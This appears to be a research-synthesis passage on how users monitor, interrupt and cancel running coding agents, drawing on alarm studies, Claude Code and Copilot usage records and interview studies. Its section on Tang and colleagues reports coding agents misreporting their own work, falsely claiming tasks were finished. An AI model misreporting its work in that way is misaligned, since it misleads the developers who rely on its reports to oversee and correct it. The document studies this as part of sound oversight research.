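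### Compliance, reliance and false alarms

Alerts are supposed to save people from having to watch. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to them. *Compliance* is the tendency to act when an alert comes, as when a user opens a run because of a notification. *Reliance* is the tendency to refrain from acting as long as none comes, as when a user leaves a run alone because no notification has come.

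Ideally, false alarms would only make people less willing to act on an alert, and missed faults would only make them less willing to assume all is well when there is no alert. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep these responses separate.

In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each 30-second trial, they had to work out whether the gauge's value had left a safe range, which changed from trial to trial, and press a key if it had. After 20 practice trials, they did 80 test trials, half of which included a failure. One group worked unaided, and the other three had an alarm that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One alarm was perfect. The other two were right only 60% of the time, one because it missed failures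 and the other because it gave false alarms. The experimenters told participants which kind of error to expect.

In the table, sensitivity measures how well participants distinguished failures from normal trials, with higher numbers being better.

| Alarm | Failures it announced, out of 40 | False alarms in 40 normal trials | Participants' sensitivity (d′) | Average response time to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
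| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. People whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond even when it was right, compared with 0.41 seconds for people with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms, and they did worse than people with no alarm on both measures in the table.

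Misses affected only reliance. Participants with the miss-prone alarm responded quickly when it sounded and caught 95% of the failures it missed, though their joystick performance suffered somewhat. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent. But during those silent periods they did worse at the joystick task than people with the perfect alarm, which Dixon and colleagues take as a sign that they kept checking the gauge. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where participants looked while flying a simulated drone and found that frequent false alarms drew their eyes towards the gauges, which supports this interpretation.

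Dixon and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that false alarms are easy to notice and annoying, so people lose trust in the whole system. If an agent product often warns wrongly that "this run may be off track", users could respond to the warning more slowly and also check the agent more often when there is no warning. The extra checking might catch a few failures, but it takes up the attention that the warning was meant to save.

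Even a fairly accurate warning will often be wrong if failures are rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* makes this point about hazard alarms, more of which are false when real hazards are rare and the designer wants few misses. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failing runs and 10% of good ones. If 20 of every 100 runs fail, the monitor gives 26 warnings, of which 18 (69%) are correct. If the agent improves and only 5% of runs fail, the same monitor's warnings are correct only 32% of the time. Makers would therefore have to improve the monitor as the agent improves to keep users responding to it.

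### Notifications that arrive during a run, and at the end of it

A notification that the run has finished comes too late to prompt a cancellation, and it may also discourage earlier looks, because someone who expects a message has less reason to keep checking whether the run is over. It is reasonable to rely on a dependable message to learn when the run ends, but not to treat the silence beforehand as a sign that the run is going well. Good and bad runs both end with a completion notice, so users cannot judge quality from its absence at minute 15.

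In the earlier example of an hour-long run, a completion notification changes nothing at minute 15. There is still a 20% chance that a silent run is failing, and a look still saves 3.3 run-minutes on average. Suppose the product also sends a warning that catches half of the failing runs by minute 15, with no false alarms. Out of 100 runs, it flags 10, and 10 of the 90 silent ones, or 11%, are failing. If a look is otherwise as accurate as before, it now saves about 1.2 run-minutes on average. For a two-minute look to be worthwhile, a run-minute has to be worth about 1.7 attention-minutes, compared with 0.6 without the warning, so the case for leaving a silent run alone is stronger.

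The two kinds of silence look the same to the user. Participants in Dixon and colleagues' study knew what kind of errors to expect and could see the gauge throughout. A user whose phone only reports finished runs has neither advantage, and could easily assume that the agent would have sent an alert if something were wrong.

Messages about a failure or a request for input are more useful because they can bring the user back to look at the run, the first of the four steps, while cancelling can still save time. If one part of a job has failed and the agent is carrying on with the rest, the user can decide whether the rest is still worth having. If the agent has paused to request a password or a decision, the user has to open the run to answer and can read the log there.

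Someone who has just returned still has difficulty recognising a fault. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without that time, they could act only on minimal information. A user who answers an agent's question from a phone between two meetings also lacks that time, and the question may have nothing to do with the fault. Someone asked to approve a payment will probably check the amount, but may not discover that the agent chose the wrong supplier twenty steps earlier.

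Agents can also ask for permission too often. After thirty harmless requests, a user has much the same reason as the students in Dixon and colleagues' study to stop treating each one as important. The requests aren't false alarms in the study's sense, though, because the agent does need an answer. The students took longer and checked the gauge, because a wrong answer counted against them and they could do nothing else with the alarm. Agent users are likely to react differently, because they can approve requests without reading them or switch on auto-approve and receive no more.

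## Usage records: how often people stop running agents

Records from Claude Code show how many users switch on auto-approve, and how often they stop the agent anyway. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Because Anthropic makes the product, its researchers could link the requests in a session and time every turn. Privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions, so they had Claude sort the sessions by difficulty and the interruptions by reason. They checked its work against internal data where they could.

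### Interruptions in Claude Code

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people came back from the holidays to narrower work tasks.

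Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, more experienced Claude Code users ran it on full auto-approve more often and also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

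Anthropic infers that new users rarely need to interrupt Claude because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The researchers call the experienced users' approach a form of active monitoring. If they are right, people who stop approving actions still look at the display. That would be better than what Parasuraman and colleagues found in their flight simulator, where people with other work to do stopped catching the machine's failures.

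In a footnote, the researchers give default settings and harder tasks as other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for permission by default, so a new user can refuse a bad command at the prompt. After switching to auto-approve, the same user has to interrupt to stop that command. Interruptions would then increase even if the user paid no more attention than before.

This effect would have to be very large to explain the whole rise. Suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether auto-approve is on, and the share of sessions using it rises from 20% to 40%. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve on and only 1% with it off. (This assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns, and it ignores users who pre-approve some commands and not others.) A gap that wide seems unlikely, so the settings probably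 explain only part of the rise.

Task difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that users interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, and experienced users may well take on more complex tasks. Such tasks may also take longer, which gives users more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, turns 1.8 times as long would be enough to raise the rate per turn from 5% to 9%. The post doesn't compare new and experienced users on tasks of equal difficulty, so it can't rule out this explanation.

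The experienced users may also have differed from less experienced users from the start. To reach 750 sessions between September 19 and the post's publication on February 18, a user had to average about five sessions a day. Some of these heavy users may have interrupted agents often in their first week too.

Figures from Anthropic's staff are another reason not to treat interruptions as a measure of attention. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff intervened less even though they presumably gained experience over those months. They may have watched just as closely and found less to correct, or they may have stopped watching.

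So the interruptions show that at least some experienced users stay near the screen after they stop approving each action, but not that experienced users watch more than beginners do.

### Why users interrupt and why Claude stops

Anthropic also had Claude work out the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the end of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
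|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
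| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

About half of all interruptions (the first two rows) could have started with something the user saw on the display. In 17% of interruptions, users found Claude slow or excessive, much like the people who abandoned an online questionnaire when its progress indicator advanced slowly. Some of those runs were surely stuck and others may have been fine, but nobody knows the proportions, so we can't tell how many of these interruptions were mistakes.

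Another 14% of interruptions came from users who already had enough help or wanted to take over. These interruptions are weak evidence that a run was failing, because the agent may already have produced something useful.

Claude inferred the reason for each interruption from its context. These inferences are probably more accurate for redirections than for cancellations, because a user who redirects the agent normally types what was wrong, while one who cancels and closes the window leaves no explanation. The post doesn't separate the two.

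### What SWE-chat adds

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains sessions that other researchers can read, from developers with public repositories who installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs coding-agent sessions and links them to commits. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from Entire's own repository.

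In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns. These users were early adopters of a logging tool, so they were presumably experienced with agents. Based on Anthropic's trend, their interruption rate should be nearer 9%, but it is closer to the rate for beginners.

Around one in seven interruptions looks more like a response to the scheduled checks that Zhou and colleagues tested than like monitoring. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent writes a plan before it changes any code, then normally asks the user to approve it. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action before the interruption was the step that ends planning, which makes up only 0.1% of all the agent's actions. A user can stop the run when asked for approval, without having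 watched anything.

Other interruptions do seem to result from users watching the agent. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory page), but it began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The mistake was visible in the activity log within seconds, and anyone who had written the request could recognise it.

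Users pushed back on finished turns about ten times as often as they interrupted running ones. The median turn in SWE-chat lasts about 20 seconds, and 90% of turns end in under a minute and a half, so a user who sees a mistake loses very little time by letting the agent finish before complaining. The difference therefore doesn't show that people notice faults late.

The pushback figure is also approximate. A small language model classified the messages, and on 100 messages that people had labelled, it correctly judged whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. It was instructed to count changes of mind as corrections, so the total includes messages like "actually, let's do X instead" even when the agent had done exactly what the user asked. The interruption count is more reliable because the session log marks interruptions explicitly.

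### Sessions that the user ended early

Baumann and colleagues had another model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. They then read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings, which ranged from 2 to 15. In the two most common patterns, either the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful, or the agent did work unrelated to the request.

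The first group is the closest thing in these records to a set of cancellations. Its sessions scored badly, but the low scores don't show that the cancellations were well-founded. The rating instructions told the model to treat an abrupt stop as a bad sign and to "weigh the ending heavily", so a promising session would also score low if the user cancelled it by mistake or because a colleague had already fixed the problem. A low rating means that the session had little to show when it ended, which follows more or less automatically from cancelling early.

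Baumann and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 fit this pattern. In a small but useful study, somebody with access to the sessions could read each one up to the interruption and, without knowing that the user stopped the agent, judge whether it was on course.

Cancelled sessions are also likely to be missing from the data. Entire saves a session's log alongside a commit. If a developer abandons everything the agent did, there is no commit and the log never reaches the public repository. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are. They calculate that if 10% of all sessions, captured or not, were abandoned ones that scored zero, the mean rating would fall from 73.2 to about 66. If the share were 30%, it would fall to about 51. (These are scenarios, since nobody knows how many sessions are missing.)

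The effect on cancellations is worse than the effect on ratings. Suppose that in 100 sessions, developers cancel 10 and drop the work, and interrupt another 10 but go on to commit something. The public data would leave out the 10 cancelled sessions, so all 10 interruptions in the remaining 90 would look like redirections. Some cancelled sessions do appear in the public data, perhaps because several sessions can contribute to one commit, but there is no reason to think they are typical.

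### How often agents ask

In Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, by contrast, users interrupted more often than the agent asked. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising.

Different counting methods probably explain much of the difference. Claude Code has a tool for asking questions, which pauses the work and shows the user a set of options. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted uses of this tool, and their data contain 8,601 of them, or roughly one for every 27 user prompts. Anthropic appears to have had Claude read the end of each turn and judge why it stopped. If Claude ends a turn by writing "I could fix this in the database or in the app, which do you prefer?", Anthropic's method would count that as a question, but a count of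 tool uses would miss it.

The users and periods also differ, and the versions of Claude Code might too. A broader definition alone could raise the 3% substantially, so the figures don't show that Claude became less willing to ask.

An agent's questions matter for cancelling because they bring the user back to the run. Zhou and colleagues complained that agents pause only when they cannot proceed. Anthropic's list is a little more encouraging, since Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches when it could have picked one itself. But none of the five common reasons was that Claude suspected a mistake in its earlier work, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Users who leave a run alone and trust the agent to ask if it goes wrong are relying on behavior that these records do not show happening often.

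### When developers notice faults

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for points where the agent's behavior departed from what the developer wanted. The sessions include 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat, so the study is not an independent check on SWE-chat. The other 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories with coding agents, and most of those took place in a code editor.

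The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 episodes, counting an episode only if the developer objected in a later message. Such an objection may come late. In one example, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a task was finished, and the agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column. Watching the activity log would have been little help, since it ended with a confident report of success.

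In 22.58% of episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming something was done before it was. The number of episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that involved misreporting rose. Someone watching a display can more easily catch an agent that visibly breaks the code than one that breaks it and reports that everything works.

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the fault after the developer explicitly corrected it, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The definition of an episode nearly guarantees this low rate of self-correction, because it excludes any fault that the agent fixed before anyone complained. The figures therefore can't help a user who sees an odd step decide whether to wait for the agent to fix it.

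The study also provides little evidence about timing within a run. A developer must have noticed the fault by the time they sent their message, but they may have seen it in the log ten minutes earlier and waited for the turn to end, or found it by testing the result. The data also exclude developers who fixed the code or threw it away without sending a message.

The study is particularly likely to miss cancelled runs. After the first search, a second pass rejected 13,778 candidate episodes for lack of evidence, about 13% of them (roughly 1,790) because the session had ended before the agent could complete the task. Tang and colleagues were right to exclude these, because an unfinished task doesn't prove that the agent misunderstood anything. But if a developer saw a run going wrong and cancelled it without comment, the study would not include it as an episode.

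One finding could help people decide when to check on an agent. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Checking is more useful when a run is more likely to fail, so it makes sense to check sooner if the last session went badly, although an episode is not the same as a failed run.

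### Why rates per turn say little about long runs

At 9% a turn, interruptions sound rare. Over a session of 20 turns, though, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85,

or about 85%, if each turn is independent of the others. At SWE-chat's 4.5% it is about 60%. Real interruptions probably come in clusters, since a user who has just stopped an agent for misreading a request may soon have to stop it again. That would make the share of sessions with any interruption lower than these figures, but interrupting would still be a routine part of using a coding agent.

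Nearly all turns in such a session are short, however. Experienced users interrupt about 90 of every 1,000 turns (9%), and only about one in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes. Whether users stop all of those long turns or none of them changes the overall rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If one turn in 100 lasted over ten minutes (a hypothetical figure), stopping all or none of those would change the rate by at most one point. The 9% therefore reflects almost entirely turns that last a minute or so, when the user has barely had time to leave.

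Splitting the rate by turn length to address this creates a new problem, because an interruption ends the turn. A 30-minute job that the user stops after two minutes appears in the records as a two-minute turn.

Suppose people start 100 runs that would each take 30 minutes, and they interrupt 20 in the first five minutes and another five later. They stop 25% of all runs, but only about 6% (five of 80) of those that last more than five minutes. The earlier people catch failing runs, the less supervision the long runs in the records will seem to need.

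The proper method, which medical researchers use for survival times, is to count the turns still running at the start of each minute and calculate the share that users interrupt before the minute ends. Neither Anthropic's post nor SWE-chat's paper reports these figures. Someone could calculate them from SWE-chat's public logs, but the data would include few long turns and would still lack the missing sessions.

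### Runs in the cloud

Cloud agents avoid part of this problem because nearly every run is long enough for the user to leave while it works. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent opened between August and November 2025, after a developer assigned it an issue. The median first run took 14.9 minutes, and half of first runs took between 10.4 and 21.2 minutes.

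Sohail and colleagues counted an intervention each time a developer tagged Copilot in a comment on one of these pull requests, which started a new run. In 58% of the pull requests, developers never did this. In the rest, the median number of interventions was two and the highest was 25. These interventions are quite different from interruptions in Claude Code. The count leaves out developers who stopped a run or steered it by typing below the log, so some runs in the 58% may have been stopped or steered.

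Their method also doesn't show when the developer reacted, because it assigns each comment to the next run that starts, whether the developer wrote it during the previous run or a day later. The comments have timestamps, so a reanalysis could separate the two cases. A cluster of comments during runs would be decent evidence that people were reading the output while the agent worked.

One pull request shows what such a reanalysis might look for. The issue asked Copilot to change a timeout in one configuration file, and Copilot edited a different file. The developer told it to undo everything, which took a second run, and then pointed it to the right file, which took a third. The wrong filename would have been in the first run's log. Perhaps the developer never opened the log, opened it too late, or saw the mistake and found it easier to comment after the run ended.

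Developers eventually merged 69% of the pull requests and closed 31% without merging. The rejected ones had slightly longer first runs (a median of 17.1 minutes, against 14.1). If every rejected pull request had been a failing run, the failure rate would be 31%, higher than the 20% in the earlier example of an hour-long run, but stopping these shorter runs would save much less time. With the same accuracy as in that example, checking a 15-minute run at minute 4 would save about 1.4 minutes of run time and take two minutes of attention, so a busy developer could reasonably leave such runs alone.

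Some of the rejected work was still useful, so even that estimate overstates the benefit of looking at an agent's progress. In one case, a developer closed Copilot's pull request and opened a new one containing all of its commits plus one more. In another, though, Copilot had edited 14 files, and the developer solved the problem by editing two. If that developer had opened the log, the growing list of files might have been a good reason to cancel.

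AgentLogs, the collection by Richards and colleagues, is better suited to finding cancelled runs. Collecting the sessions did not require an opt-in or a commit, so the 635,886 sessions include ones that ended in an error or never led to a merged pull request. For most sessions, AgentLogs also includes the final status of the automated workflow that ran the agent. GitHub's workflow system has a "cancelled" status, so a researcher could probably count the cancelled runs.

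Neither Richards and colleagues nor Sohail and colleagues publish that count, or any count of how often people opened a session log. AgentLogs can't be used to count opened logs because it has tables for repositories, tasks, sessions, log entries, pull requests, workflow runs and users, but not for page visits.

A count of cancelled workflows could also misstate how often people stop agents. A workflow might be recorded as cancelled for technical reasons, without anyone pressing "Stop session". There are also about 13% fewer workflow records than sessions, and cancelled runs could be more common among the missing records. Reading a sample of the logs up to the moment of cancellation would help identify technical cancellations and give some idea of whether the runs were failing.

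Microsoft has far more data. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed Copilot records from June 2026 covering 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to a language model. It describes sessions in which users say little and each message sets off a long loop of model calls and tool use. Richards and colleagues give the number of turns as 95.1 million, which works out at about seven per session and eight model calls per turn. They also note that Microsoft reported only totals and averages and did not release the logs. Outside researchers therefore cannot search them for runs that users stopped.

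All of these figures on stopping come from coding agents, and there are good reasons not to apply them to deep research. A developer can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic makes this point about its own results and says people may supervise agents differently where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. Google also tells users to leave while Gemini prepares the report, whereas a developer using Claude Code starts with the activity log in front of them. If anything, people probably cancel deep research less often, but this is a guess.

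### Whether anyone was looking

An interruption is fairly good evidence that somebody was at the screen. When a turn has no interruption, the record is the same whether the developer read every line and was satisfied, read every line and missed a fault, or was away.

This makes it hard to know what a company should improve. Suppose its users cancelled 10% of failing runs. Perhaps only 20% of users looked at the log, and half of those caught the fault and stopped the run. Or perhaps everyone looked, and only 10% caught it. In the first case, a well-timed notification could help a great deal. In the second, it would be useless because users were already looking, and the company would have to make the log easier to understand.

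Makers could separate these cases with data they probably already have or could easily collect. GitHub's servers must receive a request when somebody opens a session log. A desktop app can record whether its window is in front and whether the user has scrolled through the steps. For notifications, a maker could record when it sent the message, when the user opened it, and whether a stop followed. None of this measures attention directly, since a terminal can be in front while the user is away, and a sidebar that opens automatically would be recorded as viewed by everyone. Even so, these records would be much better than data on interruptions alone.

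A maker would also have to vary the display to find out whether it causes cancellations. People may open the log because they already suspect a problem, in which case they would cancel more often even if the log contained no useful information. To rule this out, the maker could randomly give some users a detailed log and others a short one, then compare how many failing and successful runs each group cancels.

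On March 19, 2026, GitHub collapsed the subagent log, which comes close to such a test. Richards and colleagues collected sessions from May 2025 to September 2026, so their data cover the months before and after the change. If the detail in the log was helping developers spot failing runs, they might have cancelled fewer of those runs after that date, or cancelled them later. Models and users also changed over the same months, and developers who never opened the log would be unaffected, so only a sharp change in cancellations in late March would be good evidence of an effect.

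Without records of this kind, the only people who know whether anyone was watching are the developers themselves, and researchers have to ask them.

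## Interviews: what people say they do while an agent works

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The hour-long video interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and nearly all used agents several times a week or more.

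These developers put in most of their effort before and after a run. They wrote standing instructions, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the code it delivered. They rarely monitored the agent in real time, and most never set out to read its reasoning. When they did look at a log, they skimmed it. One described eyeballing the log to see whether the agent's actions matched its stated reasons.

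Another participant said that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", so he began writing detailed specifications for the agent to follow. This can be sensible, because a good specification might make failures rare enough that watching the agent is no longer worthwhile.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their participants seldom watched the agent because they had split the work into small tasks. One developer said that an agent working on production software typically finished in a "few dozen seconds to a minute", which is so short that cancelling the run would save almost nothing.

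Small tasks can't be the only reason some developers watch their agents so little. One participant had runs of 15 to 20 minutes, yet he said more plainly than anyone else that he doesn't care what the agent does along the way. He reads the plan, then checks what the agent did in the end. He is only one person, but few others in the study came as close to using a long-running agent.

The participants also had less reason than most people to cancel a bad run, because most worked for companies with generous token limits. Cost hardly affected how they supervised agents, but someone paying for a metered plan might watch more closely.

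### Users who both watch and leave

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company: four software engineers, four people in design roles and four researchers. Ten of the 12 said they often watch the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions.

Pu and colleagues recruited users who waited from 15 seconds to several minutes for their agents, and asked them to describe their two or three most recent waits. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers, many of whom barely had to wait, what they did while agents were running.

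Eleven of Pu and colleagues' 12 participants switched to other work during waits, and seven used their phones or social media, so at least nine must sometimes watch the agent and sometimes leave it. Participants found it hard to choose because they couldn't predict how long a run would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Participants who stayed to watch the agent often gained little. They occasionally caught a bug but mostly found the traces illegible. One participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." Another participant regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

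*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight students and four working professionals who regularly use generative AI. They more often described leaving the agent to work. One gives the agent a prompt, does something else and comes back to inspect what it has built. Another scrolls through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in the background. A third doesn't go through much of what the agent does unless it isn't working.

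One of the 12 checked the AI's work at first and stopped after seeing it do a good job, much like the people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator. But the interviewers described people who check AI output very little before asking for examples, so the answers show that people leave agents alone but don't show how often they do.

Some people start another agent while they wait. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once, most commonly three. Participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running agents in parallel, and they typically started a second agent because they were waiting for the first.

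Ten of the 14 arranged their windows so they could see every session at a glance. They often checked only for a stopped spinner, and sometimes found an agent waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification. An agent's question can bring a user back to a run only if the user notices it, and a question in one of several terminal windows is easy to overlook.

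Long and colleagues also surveyed 16 other developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Eleven reported a problem that the questionnaire worded as "I often miss when an agent finishes, stalls, or becomes blocked", and ten were unsure when to intervene. The first statement covers both missing the end of a run, which only means getting the result a little late, and missing a stall, which may waste an hour.

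### Elapsed time as a cue

When Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants suspected trouble during a run, it was usually because of indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a large number of conversation turns. One said that after 30 minutes or an hour the agent has accumulated too much context and "starts doing random things". He was timing the whole session, so under his rule he could start afresh even when the current run had just begun.

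Long and colleagues' participants gave the example of a deployment that should take two or three minutes. If it is still running after ten, they inspect the session and decide whether to step in.

Elapsed time is an attractive cue because people can use it even if they can't follow the log. It is also somewhat informative. If 20 of every 100 runs fail, the length-only rule that Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested would flag about six failing runs and eight good ones. A flagged run would have a 43% chance of failing, compared with 20% for runs in general.

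That is a good reason to open the log, but not to cancel without reading it. A run that has taken a long time may also be nearly finished, and the earlier calculation showed that cancelling at that point requires stronger evidence.

The clock helps only people who know how long the run should take. Developers know the usual length of a deployment because it repeats much the same steps each time. The participant in Pu and colleagues' study who expected anything between five seconds and an hour had nothing to compare the clock with. A product could show how long similar runs took and notify users when a run goes well past that. The notification would reach people who had left, but more than half of the warnings in the example would be false alarms, and Dixon and colleagues found that frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly.

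Some failures also take no extra time. An agent that edits the wrong file can finish on schedule and report success.

### What people stop, and what they do next

In the clearest account of a display leading to a stop, one of Pu and colleagues' participants saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and had to stop the run. This account includes all four steps to a cancellation. It helped that the fault was easy to recognise, since someone who knows where the files are doesn't need to understand the rest of the trace.

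In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, chooses an unsuitable approach or changes more than they asked for. A user can often spot a misunderstanding or an unrequested change by comparing the log with the request, but judging the approach takes more expertise. Developers could also find any of these faults in the finished code, so these reasons alone don't show that they were watching the agent work.

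For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched developers work and asked them about it. Between August and October 2025, they observed 13 professionals using agents on their own projects for 45 minutes each. Four of the 13 intervened after monitoring the agent's thinking.

Three participants working outside their usual field closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output but didn't necessarily review the code. Two of them refused to let the agent install additional software packages. Nine others, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change. So for some developers, watching the run may make up for being unable to judge the code. This probably depends on general programming knowledge, which Pu and colleagues' non-technical participant didn't have.

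The observations probably exaggerate how much people watch. Participants were describing their thoughts aloud on a video call with researchers, which made it awkward to leave for a coffee or open YouTube. Their prompts were also short, with a median of 1.8 steps.

One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants said that when he catches a mistake, he stops the agent, rewrites his prompt and starts again from the beginning, because an agent "doesn't get back on track" when he redirects it. Another participant also found corrections during a run unreliable. A button that makes redirecting easy is of little use to these users, who would benefit more from a quick way to cancel and restart.

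His habit also makes the usage records harder to interpret, because a cancellation may look like a redirection if he types the new prompt in the same window.

Developers don't always check an agent's permission requests carefully, either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action during the run without close review.

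### Why people who rarely watch may still interrupt

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt 9% of turns, which is possible even if, as experienced developers say, they hardly watch the agent. In an invented example, a developer who glances at 30% of turns and stops 30% of those interrupts 9% of all turns and never sees the other 70% while they are running. That developer could truthfully tell an interviewer that they rarely monitor the agent.

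Some interruptions don't require reading the log. Many users who interrupted because they found Claude slow or hanging could have been reacting to a clock or a motionless screen. Some users in SWE-chat interrupted just as the agent finished planning. This fits Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, in which participants paid close attention to plans even when they ignored what came after.

The two sources also cover different people. Only four of the 17 developers listed Claude Code among their agents, while 15 listed GitHub Copilot. The interviews ended in August 2025, before the users in Anthropic's comparison had signed up. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Tasks may also have changed, since the longest turns in Claude Code grew considerably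 during the autumn.

Glancing is probably the most important of these explanations. Claude Code prints its log in the same window where developers type, so they can notice an obviously wrong command without deciding to monitor the run.

### How much the accounts can establish

The questions differed enough that nobody should average the answers:

| Study | Participants | When | What researchers asked |
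|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 developers | July–August 2025 | "What do you do when the agents are deployed?" |
| Huang and colleagues, observations | 13 developers | August–October 2025 | To work on their own task while thinking aloud |
| Huang and colleagues, survey | 99 developers | August–October 2025 | About their latest task with an agent, including whether they used more than one |
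| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers | August–September 2026 | How much autonomy they give agents, on a five-point scale, and when they intervene |
| Long and colleagues, interviews | 14 users of parallel agents | Published September 2026 | To show a real project and say what they monitor, skim or ignore |
| Long and colleagues, survey | 16 developers | Published September 2026 | To rate statements such as "I am unsure when to intervene, redirect, or stop an agent" |
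| Pu and colleagues | 12 daily agent users | Published October 2026 | To describe their two or three most recent waits |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 12 generative AI users | Published October 2026 | To recall accepting AI output "without evaluating it very closely" |

Pu and colleagues' method is the best of these for learning what happens during a run, because people recall a particular wait more reliably than they describe their habits. Huang and colleagues' survey is more useful for learning about parallel work. Thirty-one of the 99 respondents reported using multiple agents, 17 of them to work on tasks in parallel. One respondent described "always reading the output and steering", but that could mean reading a live log or reading each finished result.

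The question lists that Dhanorkar, Long, Dissanayake and their colleagues published include no question about whether a notification has ever led someone to stop a run, though one would be easy to add.

People can't report faults they never noticed, however well an interviewer words the question. For example, someone may miss an error in the log and later accept the result. One participant in research by Dissanayake and colleagues said that when busy, they might not even realise they were working mindlessly. In an experiment the researchers ran with 36 other people, participants were often highly confident even when they missed faults.

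People are also poor judges of how they spend time with AI. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the randomised trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), its 16 developers estimated that AI made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People's estimates of how often they check a log therefore deserve some suspicion too.

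The trial's researchers also labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks by hand. When developers could use AI, they spent some of their time waiting for it, and their screens showed no activity for a somewhat larger share of the time than when they couldn't use it. The recordings can't show whether developers were reading while nothing moved on the screen.

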